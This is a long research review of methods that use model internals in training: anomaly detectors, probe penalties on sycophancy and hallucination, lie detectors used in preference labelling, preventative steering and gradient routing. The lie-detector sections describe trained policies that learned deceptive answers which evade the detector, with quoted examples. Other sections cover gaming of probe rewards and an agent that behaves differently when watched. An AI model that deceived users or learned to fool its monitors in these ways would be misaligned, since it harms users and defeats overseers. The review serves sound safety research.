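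*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested a wider range of detectors. Quirky models answer correctly when "Alice" appears in the prompt and use a faulty rule of thumb when "Bob" does. A detector could therefore succeed just by checking whether "Alice" was missing. To prevent this, the researchers used 16 names of each type and kept the test names out of the trusted set. They also took the trusted questions from the easiest quarter and the test questions from the hardest. On nearly every dataset, the extra names made detection harder or did not improve it, which suggests that earlier detectors had relied partly on the names.

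A standard detector in this study measures how far a prompt's activations $h$ lie from the trusted average $\mu$,

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)},$$

where the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ makes a deviation count for less in directions where trusted activations already vary a lot. Other detectors estimated how much each part of the network affected the answer, which is closer to looking for a different mechanism. The table gives AUC scores for four of the datasets. The columns marked "best" show the highest score any detector reached, which a developer without labels could not have picked out in advance.

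| Dataset | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Detection was often nearly perfect on arithmetic. On the other datasets, results were mixed for Mistral and close to chance on average for Llama, the more capable model. In the population data, the correct answer happened to be "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones, which may have impaired detection on Llama, though not on Mistral. No similar coincidence explains the poor results on sentiment, where both models had clearly learned the quirk.

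The standard detector's average score across datasets was 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. If the scores of normal and anomalous prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a detector scoring 0.816 would catch about half of the anomalies while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of normal prompts. That is about as good as Wong and colleagues' deception probe at its middle threshold, and at that detection rate a model would still gain by cheating on many problems.

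One result does support rewarding only the normal route. The detectors worked about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer (0.828 for the standard detector on Mistral) as when it gave a wrong one (0.790), so they were responding to something other than the error, perhaps the model's method. Rewarding correct answers would reinforce the faulty rule whenever it happened to be right, and a good anomaly detector could be used to withhold that reward.

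The detectors based on each part's effect, which look for mechanisms more directly, did worse overall than those that read only activations, and combining the two didn't help. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, an earlier report from the research group EleutherAI, also found no consistent advantage for such methods, but it did find that judging whole batches of examples together worked better than judging them one at a time. That would suit reinforcement learning, which already produces answers in batches.

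*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) instead uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's output on one example would change if another example had been given slightly more weight in training. If two outputs depend on the same parameters in the same way, the method treats them as products of the same mechanism. It flags a new output that has too little in common with the trusted set. The defender receives a finished model and knows nothing about how it was trained, so the method does not use the information that ARC hopes to collect during training.

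Nobody appears to have trained a policy on flags from mechanistic anomaly detection. Johnston and colleagues suggest discarding or investigating flagged training signals, but they measured only detection. Roger and colleagues used fixed datasets and left for future work a test against reinforcement learning agents with an incentive to evade their detectors. They also expect that as a policy learns to avoid leaving evidence, it will produce fewer of the failed tampering attempts that their best probe learns from. They suggest writing such attempts by hand, or training a separate version of the model to tamper in a safe environment and collecting its failures.

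## Experiments that reward or label by internal states

Researchers have taken simple probes further than anomaly detectors by training policies on the probes' scores. One group rewarded a model for correcting its own false statements and used probes to grade the corrections. Another used a lie detector to decide which answers expensive reviewers should check. An earlier experiment used a similar reward but did not change any model's weights.

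### A penalty for sycophancy

Reward models learn from human ratings, and people often prefer answers that agree with them, so a reward model can come to favour flattery. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tried to correct this inside the reward model. They fitted a probe on about 400 labelled answers to read sycophancy from the reward model's activations, then subtracted its score $S$ from the original reward $R$:

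$$\hat R = R - \lambda S.$$

The researchers chose $\lambda$ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the reward. To test the penalised reward, they had a language model comment on 300 poems, with the user claiming to like or dislike each one. The model wrote up to 32 comments per poem, and the researchers kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more comments made the feedback follow the user's opinion more closely under the original reward and less closely under the penalised one.

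This method can only select from comments the model already writes. The experiment showed that a probe's score could rank answers usefully, but the model had no chance to learn what the probe missed.

### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B to reduce its hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as facts. Checking such statements usually takes a web search, so using the checks as a reward is expensive. The researchers therefore paid for many checks once and trained probes to predict their results.

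Gemma first wrote about 77,000 long answers on subjects such as medicine, law and biography. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, picked out about 5 million factual claims and checked each one twice. It rated 65 per cent as supported and 23 per cent as false, and left the rest undecided. The average answer contained 65 claims, 15 of them false.

Two trained probes find the false claims. One marks the words that make up a claim, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is false. When that probability reaches 0.7, the policy receives a separate prompt about the claim and has to maintain, retract or correct it. A third probe grades the corrections, and a fourth grades the retractions. In one test answer, the policy described Babe Ruth as a 12-time World Series champion, then added that the true number was seven.

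Before training, when the researchers showed Gemma its own false claims, it stood by 39 per cent of them, tried to correct 48 per cent and retracted 13 per cent. Only 15 per cent of the attempted corrections fixed the error, while 69 per cent of the retractions withdrew it. Retracting is much easier than correcting, so a policy rewarded equally for both would have little incentive to learn to correct. The researchers therefore capped the reward for a retraction at about two thirds of the maximum for a correction. They also adjusted it during training to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions near 60:40. Gemma itself judged whether each response was readable and specific, and responses that failed received no reward or a small penalty.

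The policy still learned to retract claims, which is easier, before it learned to fix them. After 60 training steps, it properly retracted half of the false claims that the probes caught but fixed fewer than 3 per cent of them. By step 360, it retracted 36 per cent and fixed 17 per cent.

### Where the 58 per cent came from

Prasad and colleagues report that the trained policy, used together with the probes, produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma on 999 test questions. The table breaks down this reduction using the average number of false claims per answer over three training runs.

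| Stage | False claims per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy writing on its own | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained policy with corrections placed in its text as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After counting the claims that those corrections settle | 7.4 | 13 points |

A user would see only the first 10 points if the probes weren't running. Those points are a side effect, because training rewarded the policy for its corrections and not for the answers that needed them. The policy made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't improve by saying less. Gemini preferred its answers to the original model's 51 per cent of the time.

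The 35 points come from the effect of a correction on the text that follows it. Once an answer contains a correction, the policy stops building on the error and seems to become more careful in general. Answers with corrections contain about 7 per cent fewer claims, which explains only a small part of the effect. The last 13 points are the net effect of the corrections themselves, which resolve about 3.1 false claims per answer but damage 0.9 true ones that the probes had flagged by mistake.

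Much of this reduction needs no training on internal states. When the original Gemma used the same probes and wrote its own corrections, hallucinations fell by 31 per cent. The trained policy cut them by 57 per cent under the same conditions, with one attempt at each correction, and by 58 per cent when the probes chose the best of 32 attempts. Training added about 26 percentage points. Ten came from the policy's own writing, nine from a stronger effect on later text and seven from better corrections.

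Training also made the policy more likely to give up true claims that the probes wrongly flagged, which the overall figure does not show. The original Gemma stood by more than a third of these claims, while the trained policy stood by almost none. The reward rules gave the policy nothing for standing by a claim, even a true one. In about 3 per cent of answers, a mistaken correction disrupted everything after it. Asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real case, the policy wrote that it knew of no such case, then kept retracting what it said about it. An honest model should also defend what it has good reason to believe, but this reward taught the policy to back down when a probe flagged a claim.

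### Whether the probes still worked

The detection probes remained accurate on the trained policy's activations. They caught 61 per cent of its false claims, compared with 62 per cent of the original model's, and 88 per cent of the claims they flagged were false. With corrections placed in the text, they caught 56 per cent, and 85 per cent of their flags were correct. The two grading probes chose equally good corrections whether they used the policy's activations or the original model's.

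Prasad and colleagues take this as evidence that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". I think their experiment is weak evidence for that claim. The probes ran on a frozen copy of Gemma during training, so it is unsurprising that the model did not learn to evade them by changing its representations, since it could not have gained reward that way. Readable representations can also survive training that makes a model's answers worse. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports that a frozen probe still gave evidence of the truth after reinforcement learning, in models that had come to give the same verdict every time. Testing whether behaviour or representations are easier to change requires a probe that reads the live policy during training.

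The experiment is a better test of semantic evasion, which here would mean the policy shifting towards corrections that the probes overrated. Gemini's grades suggest this mostly didn't happen, since the share of caught false claims that the policy properly fixed or retracted rose from 17 to 52 per cent. But the probes had learned from Gemini's grades, so a mistake that Gemini makes consistently would not show up in this comparison. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand to reduce that risk. They say longer training might still lead the policy to evade the probes.

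### The price of the reward

The researchers estimate that having Gemini grade every correction in the first 300 training steps would have cost $344,064, the price of one web search for each of 32,768 corrections per step at $35 per thousand searches. The probes needed 12.43 hours on 128 processors at $2.40 an hour each, or $3,818, about 90 times less.

That comparison leaves out the cost of the labels used to train the probes. Checking 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and grading about 660,000 corrections and retractions would take roughly 1.7 million requests. At the same price per search, they would cost about $60,000, reducing the saving on a single run to about fivefold. Later runs could reuse the probes, so the saving would grow with more training.

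A simpler alternative to using probes would be to ask Gemma itself to grade the corrections. The researchers compared the two methods on 256 corrections per claim, all written by the untrained model. The correction chosen by the probes settled the claim 34 per cent of the time. When Gemma graded each correction from 1 to 10 in writing, its top choice did so 22 per cent of the time, not much better than the 17 per cent for a single attempt. In an earlier version of the project, training a policy on Gemma's written grades made the policy hallucinate more.

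These results fit the argument that a model's activations can contain useful information that its answers lack. But the probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's grades, while Gemma was only given a prompt. A fairer test would use the same labels to train a grader that reads only the text, which would show how much of the advantage comes from the activations.

### Lie detectors in labelling

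Hallucinations are mostly errors, and correcting them doesn't lower a policy's reward. Cundy and Gleave studied a harder case, in which low-cost reviewers prefer a pleasing lie and only the lie detector makes lying risky.

They built DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 examples. Each example contains background facts given to an AI assistant, a user's question, and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one says everything has been working normally.

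The researchers used 5 per cent of the examples to train the detector on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They used another 90 per cent for preference learning and the rest for testing. As described earlier, a lie that the detector misses is worth 2, the truth is worth 1 and a lie that it catches is worth −1. The simulated reviewers then choose between the two answers at random, with probabilities that depend on these values:

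$$P(\text{lie preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}} + e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}.$$

A missed lie therefore beats the truth 73 per cent of the time, and a caught lie does so 12 per cent of the time. Cundy and Gleave's paper gives 5 per cent instead of 12, but 5 per cent is about the chance that a caught lie would beat a missed one.

If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies and the policy doesn't adapt to it, a lie earns on average

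$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t.$$

When the detection rate $t$ is above one third, the average reward for lying is less than the reward of 1 for telling the truth, so a detector that catches half of all lies should be enough to favor honesty. In practice, however, policies trained with reinforcement learning lied in more than 85 per cent of their answers when the detection rate fell much below 0.7.

### Why one third was not enough

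The formula assumes that the detector catches every kind of lie at the same rate, but a policy can learn to tell the kinds that are caught least often. If the detector catches one kind less than a third of the time, telling that kind earns more reward on average than honesty, however good the detector is overall. A policy that could predict exactly which lies would go undetected could get a reward of 2 every time, so lying would earn more than honesty under any imperfect detector. The detection rate above which honesty earns more could therefore be anywhere between one third and 1, depending on how much the policy can learn about the detector's mistakes.

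In this experiment, the policy had to learn indirectly which lies the detector missed. The detector only labeled the pairs. A separate reward model learned from those labels, and the policy then trained on the reward model's scores. To reward the lies that the detector had missed, the reward model had to learn to recognize them from the text. The 58,500 pairs included about 23,400 missed lies at a detection rate of 0.6, but only 5,850 at 0.9 and 585 at 0.99. A good detector thus protects honesty in two ways, by keeping most lies from being rewarded and by leaving the reward model few examples of the lies that are.

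Cundy and Gleave tested this explanation by training a second reward model on the exact values of 2, 1 and −1 instead of the reviewers' noisy choices. It identified about 70 per cent of the lies the detector missed at a detection rate of 0.6, and about 35 per cent at 0.88. Policies trained on it remained deceptive up to a higher detection rate than before. A detection rate of 0.7 is therefore not a safe level for lie detectors in general, since a reward model that learns faster would raise the rate needed.

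Their measurements don't fully explain how abrupt the change was. Between detection rates of 0.88 and 0.7, the second reward model's ability to recognise missed lies rose from 35 to 55 per cent, while the policy's rate of lying jumped from about 25 to 90 per cent. Part of the reason may be the way reinforcement learning balances reward against the KL penalty. In theory, the best policy for a given penalty strength $\beta$ is

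$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose 1 per cent of the reference model's answers are lies that score 0.5 more than the truth, and the rest are truthful. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value the researchers normally used, the odds of such a lie increase by a factor of $e^5$, or about 150, and these lies become 60 per cent of the answers. A small change in what the reward model has learned can therefore change most of the policy's answers.

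The policies had learned to tell lies that the detector missed. In one test, an exhibit claims that a company has reached net-zero emissions. The assistant knows that the claim is invented and that the company isn't even pursuing the goal. A user asks whether anyone has independently verified the exhibit. The dataset's direct lie is that auditors had verified everything, and the detector gave it a probability of more than 0.9999 of being deceptive. One trained policy instead wrote that nobody had verified the claims yet but that they were based on the company's public goals. That is still false, but the detector gave it a probability of about two in a million.

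This is semantic evasion, because the researchers ran the detector on the original model's activations and the policy fooled it by changing the text. The evasion was often partial. Many lies from a policy trained with a weak detector scored below the threshold used in labelling but well above truthful answers. A lower threshold on the same detector would have caught many of them, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

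### Off-policy training and the KL penalty

The policies that learned to evade the detector trained on-policy, meaning they wrote their own answers during training and learned from how those answers scored. Cundy and Gleave also used direct preference optimisation, an off-policy method that learns from the ready-made pairs in the dataset. The table shows three of their trained policies, each tested on 100 prompts. The third column, calculated with the formulas above, shows how often the reviewers preferred the lie.

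| Training method | Lies caught by the detector | Pairs in which reviewers preferred the lie | Lies told by the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| On-policy | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| Off-policy | 82% | 23% | 15% |

In the first row, the reviewers preferred the truth in most pairs, yet the policy lied almost every time because it had found lies that did better than average. The off-policy method trained on one lie and one truthful answer to each question and never generated lies of its own. It could learn roughly how often lies were rewarded, but had little chance to learn which lies were safe. Its policies lied less than 25 per cent of the time at realistic detection rates, and lied gradually more often as the detector got worse.

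The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. With a detector that caught about 70 per cent of lies, on-policy training produced undetected lies in about 90 per cent of answers when $\beta$ was below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as $\beta$ rose. At the weakest penalty, the policy began almost every answer with the same vague, cautious opening. The penalty mattered much less with a detector that caught 90 per cent of lies. It made no clear difference for the off-policy method.

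The KL penalty helps only if the reference model is mostly honest, and a dishonest one would pull the policy toward dishonesty. Because developers of reasoning models often weaken or drop the penalty, Cundy and Gleave doubt that relying on it would be practical at the largest scale. They recommend a detector that catches more than 90 per cent of lies, off-policy training, a strong KL penalty and a separate monitor not used for labelling.

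They also explain why developers might use such a scheme despite the risk. Suppose that 10 per cent of 120,000 answers are lies. Training a detector on 300 known lies and reviewing everything it flags would take about 18,000 expensive checks and catch 80 per cent of the lies. A lie would then earn an average reward of −0.4, as long as the policy didn't adapt. Checking the same number of answers at random would catch only 15 per cent of the lies, and a lie would earn 1.55 on average, more than a truthful answer.

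### Larger models

Cundy and Gleave could not say whether the scheme would work better or worse on larger models. Detectors improve as models grow, but larger reward models also need fewer examples to learn a detector's mistakes. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, using Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every policy moved about the same distance from its reference model, which makes results easier to compare across sizes.

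With a detector that caught 99 per cent of lies, undetected deception fell from 34 per cent of answers in the smallest Llama model to 14 per cent in the largest. The trend held for detectors that caught at least 80 per cent of lies, even without the largest model, which the researchers could train only once. The trend was weaker with worse detectors, especially in the Qwen models. The exact rates are less certain, because a model labelled which answers were deceptive, and its labels differed from people's on 14 per cent of answers.

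Better detection explains only part of the improvement. With detectors that caught 80 per cent of lies or fewer, larger reward models had a stronger preference for the lies that detectors missed. However, the larger reference models lied less before reinforcement learning, and the KL limit kept the trained policies close to them. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the two influences statistically and found that the reference model's honesty and the reward model's preference for lies mattered about equally in most of their experiments. The trend therefore depends partly on starting with an honest model and not letting training move it far, so heavier reinforcement learning could weaken it.

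They also tested a scheme that penalises every flagged answer, truthful or not, instead of sending it to an expensive reviewer. When the detector caught at least 90 per cent of lies, undetected deception was about 10 to 20 per cent, much as it was under the standard scheme. Cundy and Gleave had earlier seen deception rise again under this scheme when the detection rate was very high, perhaps because penalties for truthful answers gave the reward model more information about the detector.

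### Unfamiliar data

These results depend on training the detector on the same kind of data as the policy. Developers often won't have labelled lies for the task they care about, so Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained detectors on other datasets. These included MASK, which pressures models to deceive, and a set of simple true and false statements. They then applied the detectors to DolusChat.

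Undetected deception stayed close to its earlier level, but false positives rose sharply. The table uses the false positive rates that Hollinsworth and colleagues measured with detectors that caught 90 per cent of lies. The last two columns apply these rates to an imaginary batch of 1,000 answers, 100 of which are lies.

| Model | Detector's training data | False positive rate | Answers sent for expensive review | Share of those that are lies |
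|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | DolusChat | 0.3% | 93 | 97% |
| Llama 70B | MASK | 3.7% | 123 | 73% |
| Llama 70B | Simple statements | 14% | 216 | 42% |
| Qwen 32B | DolusChat | 1.9% | 107 | 84% |
| Qwen 32B | MASK | 43–67% | 477–693 | 13–19% |

In the worst case, the expensive reviewers would have to read more than two thirds of all answers, so the detector would save little. A smaller mismatch caused the same problem when the detector was trained on other models' answers and then used on a policy's own. At high detection rates, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers from an 8-billion-parameter model. Adding the policy's own answers to the detector's training data largely fixed this, but it requires new labels for each model.

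Both labelling studies have a more basic limit in what they can show about internal states. Every lie in DolusChat contradicts or omits something in the background facts, so a reader who has those facts can spot it in the text. In one example, the assistant has information that an activist's personal data has leaked to the company she is protesting against. When she asks how the preparations are going, one policy replies with advice about police patrols and counter-protesters but doesn't mention the leak. The detector gave this answer a lower probability of being deceptive than an honest answer that disclosed the leak. A monitor that compared the answer with the facts could easily detect the omission. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that such monitors would do better than probes on DolusChat, and they want to repeat the tests where a text monitor doesn't have access to the relevant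 information.

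## Steering what a model learns instead of penalising it

In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, a policy received more reward whenever it found a lie that the detector missed. Intentional design, the approach Goodfire is developing, tries to avoid that incentive. Developers use interpretability to see what a model would learn from a piece of training data, then choose which of those things it does learn. Detecting a thought doesn't reduce the model's reward, so the model gains nothing by hiding it. Nanda, too, expects training on internal states to work best when it shapes how a model generalises from its data.

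### Arithmetic in pirate speech

In Goodfire's essay of February 2026, McGrath gives the example of a model trained on many texts that contain basic arithmetic written in the voice of a pirate. The model gets better at arithmetic but also starts talking like a pirate all the time, because ordinary training can't produce one change without the other.

To separate them, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. An automated tool labels each feature with the content it responds to. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at token $t$, $d_k$ the direction of feature $k$, and $z_{t,k}$ how active that feature is. Over a text of $T$ tokens, the feature's part in the update is

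$$a_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{t,k}\,(d_k \cdot g_t).$$

The size of $a_k$ shows how strongly the text pushes on the feature, and its sign shows the direction. The pirate text also strengthened features for encouraging language and for transitional phrases beginning with "So", which have little to do with arithmetic. McGrath imagines a language model reading a list of such features for every training example and using a written constitution to decide what to keep.

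McGrath reports that projecting the pirate direction out of the gradient does not stop a model from learning pirate speech, because the model learns another way to express the same concept. To see why, let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of two internal routes to pirate speech, both zero at first, and suppose that fitting the training text requires a total of 1, so that the loss is $(a+b-1)^2$. If developers delete the gradient for $a$, training raises $b$ to 1, and the model still talks like a pirate through a route that nobody has labelled.

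### Leaving an acceptable route open

Goodfire calls its principle "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradients. *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with McGrath and Goodfire's Dan Balsam, argues that developers should change what is easiest for the model to learn, because a large network has so many dimensions that gradient descent will get around any barrier to lowering the loss.

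Nanda's version of the argument, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, requires less robustness. An intervention has to be very robust if breaking it is the only way for the model to do well on the training task. But if the model could also do well by learning something developers would accept, the intervention only has to be harder to break than that alternative is to learn.

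Emergent misalignment fits this description. A model fine-tuned on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can become malicious in general. It can fit the data either by learning to write vulnerable code or by becoming an assistant that deceives its users. In the toy calculation, let $a$ stand for the general malice and $b$ for the narrow habit. Blocking $a$ again raises $b$ to 1, but this time developers prefer that outcome. Once the narrow habit fits the data, little error remains to make the model relearn the malice elsewhere.

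Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Helena Casademunt, Nanda and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies on this. Developers find the directions of the unwanted concepts and remove them from the activations throughout fine-tuning, using the projection described earlier, $h - (h \cdot s)\,s$. Later layers then can't use the concept to fit the data. The gradient passes back through the same projection, so it doesn't push earlier layers' activations along $s$ either. Developers stop ablating after training. Nanda says the method seems to "somewhat work". It should not work on the pirate text, because every sentence there requires pirate speech and a model blocked from one way of producing it can only learn another.

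### Supplying the trait during training

Preventative steering adds the unwanted trait during fine-tuning, the reverse of ablation. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed it in 2025 together with persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as sycophancy, hallucination or "evil". *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) uses the method as a baseline. In its version, the vector $v$ is the difference between a model's average activations when prompted to show the trait and when prompted to suppress it. Fine-tuning is done with the activation $h$ replaced by $h + \alpha v$ at every token, and the vector is removed afterwards.

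In the toy calculation, adding 1 during training changes the loss to $(a+b+1-1)^2$, which is already zero, so neither route grows. Matching the training text still requires pirate speech, but the vector supplies it, so the weights don't have to change. When the developers remove the vector, the model speaks normally.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tested the method on a side effect of teaching a model new facts. To a model, an unfamiliar fact resembles an invented one, so learning new facts can also teach it to make things up. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each phrased as 20 different conversations. Accuracy on the facts rose from 6 to 93 per cent, but hallucination rose too. Subtracting the hallucination vector from the finished model brought hallucination back to its original level but cut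 accuracy to 37 per cent. Adding the vector during training reduced hallucination by the same amount and left accuracy at 79 per cent. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not fall.

They also steered during training on harmless data, which would not have increased the traits by itself. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their ordinary levels to about zero. The toy calculation predicts this, because if fitting the text requires no extra sycophancy and the vector adds some, the weights have to learn to offset it. The reduction was welcome here, but it means the method can push a trait below its starting level.

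Later tests gave conflicting results on how well steering suppresses a trait. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that persona vectors reduced emergent misalignment by about 95 per cent. Computing the vectors took less than an hour on one processor. The paper still recommends mixing selected safety examples into the training data. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found much weaker suppression in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on data that teach sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait scores to between 89 and 100 out of 100. The table shows the effects of the strongest steering. Its last two columns give the share of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench, a standard safety test.

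| Model | Trait | Trait score with steering | Harmful requests, no steering | Harmful requests, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 60 | 20% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 28 | 8% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76 | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77 | 72% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 95 | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70 | 91% | 6% |

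Steering with the hallucination vector hardly reduced hallucination in Llama, but it cut compliance with harmful requests by almost two thirds. Training on the hallucination data had also weakened the models' refusals, and the vector may have captured that change better than it captured hallucination. Each figure comes from a single run. Tang and colleagues also steered only one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them, which may explain some of the difference in suppression. MMLU scores stayed steady while refusals changed a great deal, so a capability test alone would have missed the side effect.

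AI companies don't appear to rely on preventative steering yet. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) notes that it is not commonly part of production post-training. Researchers have extended steering during training to reinforcement learning. *VSPO* (2026) uses vectors to vary the responses a policy learns from.

### Gradient routing

An older method, gradient routing, leaves the activations alone and controls which weights each example can change. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced it. Developers attach a mask to each kind of training data. The mask multiplies the gradient, usually by 0 or 1, as it flows back through chosen parts of the network. The model's predictions during training don't change, but what it learns from the masked data collects in one region, which developers can later delete.

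The largest test used a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", and routed their gradients to 80 dimensions in each of the first eight layers. After training, they deleted those dimensions, repaired the general damage with 32 steps on ordinary text, and then tried to restore the lost knowledge by retraining on two examples of hazardous biology. The deletion had weakened the model's knowledge of hazardous biology but not removed it. After retraining, the loss on hazardous biology was still 0.182 above its original value, compared with 0.032 on ordinary text. This means the model gave the correct token about 17 per cent less probability on average in hazardous biology and 3 per cent less in ordinary text.

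When Cloud and colleagues left the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement, the biology loss was still 0.171 higher. Unlabelled knowledge had gathered in the same region. They call this absorption. Their explanation is that once the region contains useful features, those features also help with related text, which leaves less error to train the same features into other parts of the network.

In a second experiment, the policy could tell when it was being watched. An agent moved around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond, which it should reach, and a ghost, which it should avoid. The reward distinguished the two only in some episodes, and the agent could see which ones. Ordinary training penalised it for reaching the ghost in those episodes, and it learned to avoid ghosts there and seek nearby ones in the rest. With gradient routing, labelled episodes updated either a diamond module or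 a ghost module, and after training the researchers used only the diamond module. With labels on 5 per cent of squares, this agent did about as well as the alternatives did with six times as many. It never had a reason to hide its interest in ghosts, because no reward depended on that interest. However, the method works only if developers can remove the unwanted behaviour and still have a working policy, which Cloud and colleagues acknowledge will often not be possible.

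### Tests on real preference data

The experiments above used small models or artificial data. In the Goodfire study *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried related methods on realistic post-training runs with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Most of the runs used Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Ai2 (2026), the research institute that publishes Dolci, also releases intermediate versions of its Olmo models, so Goodfire could compare its changes with the official training.

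Before training, the researchers used SAE features to find which concepts were more common in the preferred answers, and from this predicted what the model would learn. For broad groups of features, the predictions explained about 90 per cent of the variation in how much each group changed after training ($R^2 = 0.9$). For behaviours tied to one type of prompt, the figure was 58 per cent. The researchers also traced unwanted lessons to the examples behind them. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes prompts that put a harmful request inside a story, where the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. Training on Dolci did make models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Ordinary tests would easily miss other lessons, such as praising users who ask nonsensical physics questions.

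Bhalla and colleagues treat CAFT, preventative steering and gradient routing as ways of "explaining away" a concept so that the model doesn't need to learn it. They did not test ablation or routing, but they compared steering with data filtering, prompts that ask for the unwanted trait during training, and reward shaping. Reward shaping subtracts a measure of the concept from the reward, as Papadatos and Freedman's penalty on sycophancy does, or adds it to encourage the concept. Only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones.

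This result counts against the claim that steering is better, since reward shaping is similar to the probe penalties that critics warn about. Reward shaping may have been safer here because these runs used direct preference optimisation, which gave the model little chance to find answers that the measurement misjudged.

### Pressure on unlabelled components

Critics object that choosing among labelled features works only if the labels cover everything that matters. If they don't, training will teach the unwanted lesson through features that nobody has labelled or that developers have misunderstood. Goodfire's prediction results can't settle this, because they compare changes within the groups of features that the SAE found, so a lesson outside the SAE's dictionary would not lower the 90 per cent figure.

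The most direct test comes from Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give bad financial advice, after which 40 per cent of its answers to unrelated test questions were misaligned. From an SAE with tens of thousands of features, they chose 20 that could both cause the misalignment in the original model and repair it in the fine-tuned one. They then fine-tuned the original model again with an added loss. For features that rise with misalignment, it was

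$$\sum_k \max\left(0,\; z_k^{\text{model}} - z_k^{\text{base}}\right)^2,$$

where $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is the feature's activation in a frozen copy. Features that fall with misalignment had the mirror image. Averaged over six kinds of bad advice, this reduced emergent misalignment by 93 per cent, while the models still learned to give the bad advice. It also offered a better trade-off than preventative steering.

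With more passes through the same data, however, the misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It still returned when the researchers froze every layer after the penalised one. Restoring the original model's activations at that layer while the model wrote its answers removed the misalignment, so the signal was still passing through the layer, in directions that the 20 features did not cover. This is what the critics predict, and it happened even though the model had an acceptable lesson available. Nanda's condition may therefore only delay the misalignment if the narrow lesson leaves some error for training to reduce.

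BLOCK-EM penalises features, so its failure doesn't show that steering would fail in the same way. But Bhalla and colleagues saw something similar when they steered a model by adding a refusal vector while it trained on preferred answers, some of which complied with harmful requests. Afterwards, the same vector had less effect on the model's refusals, and a vector recomputed from the trained model was also weaker than normal, though by less. They suspect that the model had learned to work around the intervention. Adding the vector to the rejected answers instead, where it could account for refusals that training was discouraging, preserved the direction better. Steering can therefore damage a direction that auditors might want to use, depending on how it is done.

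Labelled features can also cover too much. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning one formatting habit, such as bold text, other habits such as tables and emojis usually declined too. SAE features were more selective than other tools but had less effect overall. Among four unwanted behaviours tied to particular prompts, the best intervention produced a statistically reliable reduction only in inventing web links on sensitive topics.

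Methods that don't involve a model's internals can also fail to prevent unwanted learning. Bhalla and colleagues filtered examples of one strange genre of fan fiction out of the preference data, but training still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They had found many more such stories in the data from an earlier training stage, and suspect that related examples left in the preference data amplified what the model had already learned.

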